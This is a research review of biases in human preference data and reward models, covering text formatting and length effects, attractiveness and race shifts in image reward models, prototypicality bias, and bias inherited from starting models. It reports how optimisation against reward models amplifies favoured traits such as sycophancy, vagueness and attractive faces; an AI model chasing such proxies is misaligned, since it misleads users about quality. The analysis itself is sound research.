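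An answer can be both varied and familiar, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. "Fill the kettle halfway with water, add a cup of vinegar, boil it and leave it for an hour" uses only common words and repeats only "it". Psychologists study familiarity from previous encounters, whereas this measure of variety concerns repetition within a few lines. Someone can enjoy a conventional style and still be annoyed to read the same phrase twice in one paragraph.

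Either a dislike of repetition or a preference for specific answers could explain the result. An answer that names the acid, the mineral deposit and the heating element uses more different words than one that calls each of them "the stuff". To check whether proper names were responsible, Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, and the effect fell from 16.8% to 13.3%. When they instead left out common function words such as "the" and "of", it was 11.7%. Neither check rules out specific vocabulary in general, so voters may have been rewarding useful detail.

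If voters mainly dislike repetition, variety should stop helping once an answer no longer sounds repetitive, but if they like variety for its own sake, or the detail that comes with it, more of it should keep helping. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumed that each additional bit of variety has the same effect on the score. It did find that variety mattered more in long answers (16.5%) than in short ones (4.5%), perhaps because readers have less patience with repetition when there is more to read.

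A direct comparison would need a measure of how probable each answer is. The researchers had tried one on an earlier version of the data, using the French language model CamemBERT, and found that the measure added nothing once they accounted for length and readability. They didn't repeat the test on the new data, so the French votes don't yet confirm or contradict the typicality bias.

### Finding preferences without a list

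Style control can adjust only for features that somebody thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tried to discover the features from the data. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's shows how the two differ, but in a form that people can't read.

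To make these differences readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on them, a small neural network that compresses its input into a set of features and is trained to rebuild the input from those features. It had 32 features for each dataset but could use only about four at a time, which makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable kind of difference. A language model was then given five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described what distinguished the answers, for example "uses emojis".

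Such descriptions can be wrong, so Movva and colleagues tested them. For each description, another language model read 300 new pairs and marked which answer fitted it better. The researchers kept a description only if these marks agreed with the feature's values more than chance would explain. They then used a regression to check whether raters tended to choose answers with the feature, adjusting for the difference in length.

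They analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For five of the datasets, they report how well the features predicted raters' choices compared with a reward model trained on the same data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

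Many of the 32 features concern substance, such as whether an answer gives concrete suggestions, so the result doesn't mean that surface features explain two thirds of what raters want. The strongest feature in the Arena data was refusing the request, which lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

On the Arena data, a simple classifier that was given the two answers but not the question predicted votes almost as well as the reward model did. Its AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.716 for the reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Voters could be going largely by general qualities that they like in any answer. But Movva and colleagues point out that an answer often reveals the question, so the classifier may not have needed it.

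In the Arena data too, answers with more headings, lists and bold text had a higher win rate than their rivals, at roughly 59.5% against 40.5%. This 19-point gap is larger than the effects in the French study, partly because Movva and colleagues did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. Some of the gap may therefore exist because better models also format more.

### When tastes reverse

Across the datasets, raters consistently preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs, and direct answers to evasive ones. Other preferences often varied by dataset. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's users liked an informal tone, while in PRISM, where people often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, informality hurt an answer more than any other feature. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred a model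 to deflect unethical requests, but Arena's users preferred it to comply.

Some of these differences may reflect what people wanted at the time. A joke is welcome in a Reddit thread about bad dates but out of place in an answer about abortion. Raters may therefore be responding reasonably to context when b, the value of a surface feature to a rater, changes between datasets. A reward model trained on a mixture of the datasets would have to learn when each preference applies.

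The answers that raters have to choose between also affect the results. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that these answers lost because they addressed the user's question less directly. When a user asked how to build a website, the annotator chose an answer that explained how to do it over one about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since about three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

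Raters within the same dataset disagree as well. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in the dataset. Annotators also differed most on this preference, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's taste for lists from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

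Some annotators also explained their choices. One had asked about a cycling route and wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". For this person, the list was part of what made the answer good.

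## Do attractive faces distort ratings of images?

A preference for attractive faces, like one for numbered lists, may not always be a bias. A list can help its reader, and someone who asks for a portrait may well want an attractive face. But a person's looks have no bearing on whether a picture is sharp, realistic or true to the prompt, and raters may confuse attractiveness with these qualities.

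Attractive faces could plausibly distort image ratings, since people credit attractive strangers with intelligence and trustworthiness, a bias known as the attractiveness halo. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people also rate pictures of attractive faces as higher in image quality. They then looked for the same bias in image reward models.

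### Ranking real photographs as if a model had made them

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

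The main test compares only the two real photographs in each set. If both are equally good photographs, a rater who judges fidelity has no reason to favour the better-looking person. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences. These averages tended to be above zero under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

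Participants asked to rank images by aesthetic preference are arguably following the instructions when they put an attractive face first. The fidelity result is better evidence of a confound, although the word "quality" in the fidelity instruction was somewhat ambiguous.

The effect was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028), but this comparison is less certain than the main result because the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056.

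Participants also tended to rank faces higher if they found them trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect. That fits the weak and inconsistent effects of repeated exposure on how much people like faces, but a sample of 47 could easily miss a small effect. Participants rated how familiar a face seemed, which isn't the same as how often they had seen it.

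### Is it the face or the photograph?

Participants rated attractiveness after they had ranked the faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it more generously. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The same bias would also explain why participants tended to rate the faces they ranked first as more trustworthy.

Another possibility is that the pictures of attractive people were better pictures. Good lighting and a flattering angle can make a photograph look more professional and its subject more attractive, and raters would then be right to rank it higher. Mannering and colleagues assume that the real photographs were of comparable fidelity, noting that none has the collection's "blurry" label. They also ran a detector of AI-generated images. In 87 of the 100 sets, it rated the generated faces, on average, as more likely to be fake than the real ones. But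 this result concerns the difference between real and generated pictures, while the main test compares two real ones.

*Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which people rated 109 real faces, photographed to a similar standard, for attractiveness and other qualities. The researchers then told them that about half of the faces were AI-generated and asked them to judge each one as real or fake. The 145 people in the analysis were more likely to think a face was real if they had found it attractive. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated*, this tendency rose steadily with attractiveness for men, while women also found very unattractive faces more real.

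Raters who judge fidelity may therefore favour attractive faces because those faces look more real to them. However, participants saw each face for only half a second and were not asked which picture was better. Makowski and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which generated faces seemed less real when a separate group had found them more attractive.

Tracking raters' eyes could show whether they look for flaws in an image or mainly at the person in it. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, recorded the gaze of 30 people as they chose between AI-generated pictures, which took 11 seconds on average. But they analysed only which picture people looked at, not which part of it.

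### How far could looks move a leaderboard?

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, one supplying real photographs and the other AI-generated faces. In one contest they entered the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set, and in the other they did the reverse. They ran each contest 10,000 times, shuffling the votes each time.

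| Contest | Average attractiveness (AI, real) | AI lead in Elo points, fidelity wording | AI lead, aesthetic wording | AI lead, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attractive AI faces, less attractive real faces | 67.9, 34.1 | 117 | 131 | 124 |
| Less attractive AI faces, more attractive real faces | 53.7, 63.5 | 3 | −24 | −12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive than the AI faces, they led by only 12 points, winning about 52% of votes, and under the fidelity wording the AI faces were still slightly ahead.

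The two contests are unequal because the attractiveness gap was 34 points in one and 10 in the other. Going by the averages in the table, participants rated the generated faces about 12 points more attractive overall than the real ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports higher attractiveness ratings for AI-generated faces, though it notes that another study found the reverse for computer-generated faces.

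If the Elo lead grows in proportion to the gap in attractiveness, the two contests together imply that ten extra points of attractiveness add about 31 Elo points, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to just over 54%. The same calculation gives the AI faces a lead of about 19 Elo points when both sides are equally attractive. This estimate is rough because it fits a straight line to only two results, but it suggests that participants did not favour the real photographs for being real. They may not have been able to tell which faces were real.

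This weakens the paper's claim that attractiveness can override fidelity, since attractiveness can't override a difference that raters don't see. Some evidence suggests that people can see it. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) found that participants judged faces to be real more often when they were real than when they came from a diffusion model, the type of generator Mannering's team used. Earlier work with an older type of generator found the opposite.

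Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a demonstration of a possible weakness, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard. A real competitor wouldn't supply only attractive faces against a rival's least attractive ones, and many prompts don't ask for a face.

### What raises the score of a face?

Mannering and colleagues examined five image reward models: PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. They took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as blond hair, a pointy nose or attractiveness. They edited each photograph four times for each of 40 attributes, producing 16,000 images. They calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit when the prompt was "a photo of a face".

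Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute in four of the five models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, where it tied with a pointy nose to two decimal places. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, behind three other attributes. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each image, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward, while for the other models it mostly shrank but remained.

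The instructions to raters may explain part of the difference. ImageReward's raters had to consider how well an image matched the prompt, its fidelity and whether it was harmless, while PickScore's raters clicked on the image they preferred. But the two models also learned from different images and prompts.

The editing model learned what "attractive" means from labelled photographs, so its edits may also have made faces younger or images cleaner. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training data included real images. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Some of this may again be due to better photography.

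They also tested two models as controls, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, reasoning that neither had learned from human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for either. CLIP measures how well an image fits a caption and was the starting point for several of the preference models. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a poor control for human taste because it was trained on scores given by people. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced those scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. It also found that the predictor was more likely to give an image a high score if the caption mentioned women, and less likely if it mentioned men.

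One pair of pictures illustrates how attractiveness might outweigh visible flaws. Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 2022, produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, then produced an unattractive face with the same structure and no obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's picture higher. The researchers picked this pair as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

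### Asking for an unattractive face

Developers use these scores to train image generators as well as to evaluate them. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight models on Arena's image leaderboard in August 2026 and found that at least ten had gone through some form of preference training.

To see what such training does to faces, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise its HPSv2.1 score, and a smaller face generator to raise its PickScore. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a model trained on people's ratings of photographs. In both cases, average attractiveness rose during training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

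They also used ReNO, which leaves the image generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from, step by step, to raise the reward model's score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and the reward model was HPSv2.1. Over 20 steps, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and their average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The average attractiveness of faces from SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less well to begin with, rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

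HPSv2.1 scores images against the prompt, so it should have scored these lower as they moved away from what the user had asked for. This result is therefore harder to dismiss than the correlations. A user who asks for an ordinary portrait may be pleased with an attractive one, but here attractiveness makes the image worse by the user's own standard. The adjustment may also have removed visual flaws, which would explain some of the higher scores but not the change of face.

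The problem extends beyond faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested reward models on requests for deliberately ugly or negative images, which an artist might want. The models penalised such images even when they matched the prompt perfectly.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. They replaced each score S with

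Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. If β₀ is negative, the formula takes off the same amount for each unit of attractiveness. They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The squared term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The mutual information I(A; Ŝ) measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness reduces uncertainty about its new score, and it is zero when the two are independent. A larger λ puts more weight on removing the influence of attractiveness.

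They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores for Stable Diffusion v3.5 images fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and were at most 0.11 after it. The uncorrected correlations were lower than in the editing experiment, probably because these images differed in many ways besides attractiveness.

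The correction removes whatever correlates with predicted attractiveness, including real quality. If a generator's attractive faces also tend to have fewer distorted eyes, the formula will remove some of the score they earned for the eyes. Xu and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they corrected LLM judges' verdicts. Mannering and colleagues measured how much the corrected scores still depended on attractiveness, but not whether they agreed better with people's judgements of quality. The formula also isn't suitable for prompts that ask for an attractive face.

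### More skin and fewer minorities

Reward models can change other things the user didn't ask to change. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied ReNO to full-body pictures of men and women doing everyday things, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. They used one model to detect sexual content and another to measure how much skin was visible.

PickScore had the largest effect. Optimising for it raised the share of images with sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in visible skin was also more than twice as large for women. PickScore's training data came from anonymous users who wrote their own prompts and clicked on the picture they preferred, so some of them may have wanted sexualised images. If so, their votes could accurately record what they liked but still be a poor basis for rating other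 images, such as a picture of someone eating a pizza.

In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues began with noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised the noise and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Of the images that first showed an Asian, Black or Latino person, an average of 89% showed someone who looked White after optimisation for HPS, and 76% did after optimisation for ImageReward.

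Some of this change had nothing to do with human preferences. The study's baseline reward, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image, turned 20% of the images White by the same calculation. PickScore, the model that most increased sexual content, turned 21% White, hardly more than the baseline. ImageReward, the model least affected by attractiveness in Mannering's tests, was among the worst for race. Instructions that focus raters on fidelity may therefore reduce one bias and leave another in place.

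The direction of gender change also depended on the test. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 portraits for HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. In Abdel Magid's experiment, ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men. The prompts named occupations such as pilot and firefighter, which may have pulled the images towards the gender that usually holds each job.

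Scores for existing images support this explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The reward models tended to score men higher for occupations that are mostly male in the US, and women higher for those that are mostly female. However, men still scored higher in many mostly female occupations, while women hardly ever scored higher in mostly male ones. HPS and ImageReward also tended to rank White people highest whether the prompt described someone as friendly or dishonest.

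The percentages for race are approximate. The supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score* explains that the researchers assigned each image to the group it most resembled in a database of real faces, and that race can't be reduced to appearance. They measured resemblance with CLIP, which HPS is based on, so the classifier and HPS may share some errors. The groups also differed greatly in size, with 461 Black and 78 Latino starting images.

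### Typical but wrong

A preference for images of the usual holder of a job is one case of a preference for typical images. Typicality means something somewhat different here than it did for text. Psychologists call a robin a more prototypical bird than a penguin because people see it as a better example of the category. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic metrics score prototypical images too highly.

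The researchers built 45,400 pairs of images in which the more typical image did not match the prompt. One prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Some pairs show objects, and others show people who do or don't fit a stereotype. The table shows how often each metric scored the correct image higher, and how often most of the human judges chose it, in a sample of 900 pairs.

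| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |

A metric that couldn't count branches and had no bias towards cats or cockroaches would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, so something about the incorrect images must have raised their scores. Image quality probably wasn't the reason, because two automatic measures of it gave nearly identical averages for the correct and incorrect images.

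The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because Roy and colleagues asked their six annotators which image better matched the prompt, whereas PickScore predicts which image a person would prefer. Someone could notice that the picture of the cat has the wrong number of branches and still prefer it to a picture of a cockroach. The results show that PickScore is a poor test of whether an image follows its prompt, but not that it misrepresents the choices it was trained on.

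Roy and colleagues then trained their own metric, ProtoScore, on 12,000 other pairs of the same kind. It scored the correct image higher in 91% to 98% of cases, slightly more often than annotators chose it. But ProtoScore and the annotators agreed only a little more often than they would have if their errors were independent (κ of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they mostly erred on different pairs. Roy and colleagues describe ProtoScore as a first attempt at a remedy, not a general replacement for existing metrics.

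## Does the reward model learn the raters' bias or bring its own?

Image reward models may have learned to prefer typical but wrong pictures from the people whose choices they trained on. But several of these models are built on CLIP, which learned from captions rather than ratings, so the preference may have come from CLIP. Text reward models also have two possible sources of bias, the preference pairs and the language model they are built on (the starting model).

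A reward model that scores the descaling answer with the numbered list too highly may have learned this bias from raters, in which case labels without the bias would have prevented it. But if the starting model already had a bias towards lists, that bias could persist in the reward model even when the raters were indifferent to them.

### Do reward models lean further than people do?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models score chatbot answers higher when they have more of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer with more of the feature. Because a rewrite can also introduce unintended changes, such as an awkward phrase, GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, and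 the researchers compared the two rewrites. These form a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature.

Four reward models scored the pairs. Two were built on Gemma 2 and two on a version of Llama 3. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote determined the human preference.

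People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models in 47.5%. The models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. But they chose the more structured version about as often as people did, in 89.5% of pairs, and the sycophantic version slightly less often. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

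That last figure is hard to interpret, because the people often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. For these features, we can learn very little from the human verdict on a single pair, and a reward model that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong. The averages are more informative. Random voting would pull them towards 50%, so it can't explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

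Vagueness had the highest agreement, at 85.7%, but the three judges were the researchers, who knew what the test was for. Vagueness is also not strictly a surface feature, because an answer that replaces specific claims with general ones loses some of its substance. A model that prefers such an answer is misjudging quality.

The rates for people and for models also mean different things. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score. If it has learned to score lists even slightly higher, it will choose the list in every pair that is otherwise equal, while raters with the same slight preference might choose it 55% of the time. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that the model exaggerates what people like. But this difference can't explain the result for length, where the models leaned towards longer answers and people leaned towards shorter ones.

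### What was in the labels?

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs to see whether the models could have learned these preferences from them. When only one of the two answers had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They treat the labels as human choices, although Skywork pools several datasets, including one designed to train less biased evaluators.

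The labels, the reward models and the people who judged the rewritten answers all favoured lists, so the models may simply have learned what people like.

Jargon is different, because the labels slightly favour it but the people who judged the rewritten answers clearly did not. Both groups may have been right. In ordinary pairs, the answer with more technical terms often comes from a model with more knowledge of the subject. In the rewritten pairs, GPT-4o had added the terms without improving the answer. A reward model that learned to value jargon from the ordinary pairs would misjudge the rewritten ones, even if the raters who supplied its labels never liked jargon for its own sake.

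The labels don't obviously explain why the models preferred longer answers. In the training sample, length had about the same correlation with people's choices as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. The models' preference may have come from the starting models, from other features that go with length, or from information that GPT-4o added when it made an answer longer.

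Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases out. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label, so the preferred answer was now the one without the feature. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

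| Feature | Change in how often models choose it (95% interval) | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

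After retraining, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after retraining came from separate samples, when both come from the same pairs. The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, still above the human 33.7%. They chose the version with jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human 20.9%.

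The response with the feature loses in every added pair, so training on these pairs pushes the model away from the feature even if the model didn't overvalue it before. That probably explains why disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favored more than people did. We also can't tell from the success with jargon where that bias came from, because the added pairs would work equally well against a bias learned from the labels and one already in the starting model.

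### A few hundred pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that controlled how much the labels favoured formatting. The researchers started with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained formatting such as bold text or a list. To the remaining 71,600 or so pairs, they added a small number in which an answer with the formatting beat one without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested it on 200 answers with and without the formatting.

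| Pairs added | Share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A hundred pairs were thus enough to make a model that had been indifferent to lists prefer them in more than 70% of cases. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why. A model can learn the value of a feature directly only from pairs whose answers differ in it. In this dataset, only the added pairs set an answer with a list against one without, and the list was always preferred. Raising the score for lists therefore always lowered the loss on those pairs, so the model kept raising it until training ended.

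Human labels are less consistent. Some raters dislike lists, and a dataset with a 60% preference for them contains four pairs against lists for every six in favour. The experiment shows that a small, consistent source of labels, such as one contractor's instructions to its staff, could bias a reward model. It doesn't show that a slight preference among ordinary raters would have as large an effect.

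The row with no added pairs is more direct evidence about the starting model. This reward model's preference data contained no bold text, yet it preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. The margin of error for 200 answers is about seven points, so the preference may be real but only just exceeds what chance would produce. If it is real, an obvious possible source is the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which used bold text in 54% of its answers to the 805 AlpacaEval benchmark prompts. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 preferred answers with other qualities that resemble emphasis, such as short, definite sentences.

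### What optimisation does with the bias

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the bias reaches a model's output. They used best-of-n sampling with the reward model that had learned to score bold text and lists higher. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

In the simple calculation for the kettle answers, a reward model that favours lists even slightly would always choose one from a large number of equally good candidates. The actual increase was nine points for bold text and seven for lists. Real candidates differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a preference for lists decides the outcome only when their scores are otherwise close. For some prompts, it may also be that all or none of the candidates had lists.

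Training on the reward model's choices had a similar effect. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each prompt, paired the best-scoring answer with the worst-scoring one, and trained Llama on these preference pairs with DPO. Afterwards, Llama used more bold text and more lists, even when the labels came from the reward model that had seen no formatting in its training data.

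The increase was larger when they repeated the cycle. The model trained on a third of the prompts, then wrote new answers to the next third, which the reward model labelled. After one round and about 20,000 pairs, the trained model used as much formatting as one trained on all 60,000 pairs at once, and it used more after each further round.

A likely reason is that each round measures drift from the previous round's model rather than the original. In theory, one round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), so three rounds multiply it by e^(3r/β), the same as one round with the penalty cut to a third. In the kettle example, one round multiplied the odds of a list by 148, so three would multiply them by more than three million. Real training falls far short of these limits, but the calculation shows why a small bias can become habitual over repeated rounds.

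### Every possible one-word answer

So far, the evidence that starting models contribute is indirect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the starting models' influence by having ten reward models score every possible single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A complete search is possible because models based on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and those based on Gemma 2 about 256,000. The researchers repeated the search for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

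They then checked whether words that are more frequent in English get higher scores. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which frequency had a significant positive effect.

| Question | Frequency alone | Adjusted for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment is necessary because common words tend to be more positive than rare ones. "Love", for example, is both a common word and a sensible answer to what the best thing ever is. When Christian and colleagues adjusted for each word's sentiment, most of the evidence for a frequency effect disappeared for "best", and some of it disappeared for "greatest". For "worst", the effect remained after the adjustment. Positive words are bad answers to that question, so sentiment can only have hidden a frequency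 effect there.

The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect, but the counts are weak evidence for it. "Best" and "greatest" are practically the same question, yet one has an adjusted count of two and the other five. The adjusted analysis also needs a sentiment score for each word, so it may have used fewer words, which can make an effect lose significance without getting smaller. Whether a word is a good answer also depends on more than sentiment. "War" and "ransomware" are both negative, but "war" is more frequent and a better candidate for the worst thing ever.

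Christian and colleagues suspect that the link between word frequency and scores may come from the starting model, which had to learn which words are common in order to predict text. A reward model is supposed to measure qualities such as helpfulness, which have nothing to do with how often a word occurs. The same study found that reward models with the same starting model tended to rank words similarly. Similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard explained much more of the resemblance than a shared starting model did, but the two explanations are difficult to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma models were in the top five, while all six Llama models were between 10th and 20th place.

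People also tend to prefer common words, so a frequency effect could come from the raters' labels. The reward models' scores would look the same whether the bias came from the labels or from the models themselves.

### Same labels, different starting models

Two reward models in the single-token study suggested a better test. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma 2 and the other from Llama 3.2. The Gemma version gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama version to "freedom". The labels were identical, so they can't explain the difference.

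In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The researchers used the same ten reward models to score 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for something good, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

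The same pattern appeared in the starting models' own probabilities. Llama was more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words, both before and after instruction tuning. The base-model result matters because developers often use preference data in instruction tuning, so a difference that appeared only after tuning might have come from an earlier set of raters.

To compare the starting models more fully, Christian and colleagues used the equation behind DPO. If training with a reward r multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), then any two language models π₁ and π₂ imply a reward that would turn the first into the second:

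r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer the reward favours. They gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce, because otherwise the largest ratios come from junk that neither would write. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the change from Gemma to Llama. "Love" scored second lowest, and the lowest was a pair of asterisks, which starts bold text in Markdown.

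Gemma's tendency to start its answer in bold therefore set it apart from Llama even more than its preference for the word "love" did. *From Lists to Emojis* also reports more bold text from Gemma 2 9B, which used it in 87% of its AlpacaEval answers, compared with 54% for Llama 3 8B. If reward models inherit their starting model's formatting tendencies as they do its word preferences, those built on Gemma should score bold text higher than those built on Llama after training on the same labels. Christian and colleagues tested this for value words but not for formatting.

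In a controlled experiment on value words, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and preference pairs, and recorded the scores during training. With the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start, narrowed, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With another collection, Unified Feedback, using more pairs left a smaller gap at the end of training, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it.

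More data doesn't always have this effect. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models by other developers, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed widely after more than 630,000. But the method used to train those two was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved that model's preferences too.

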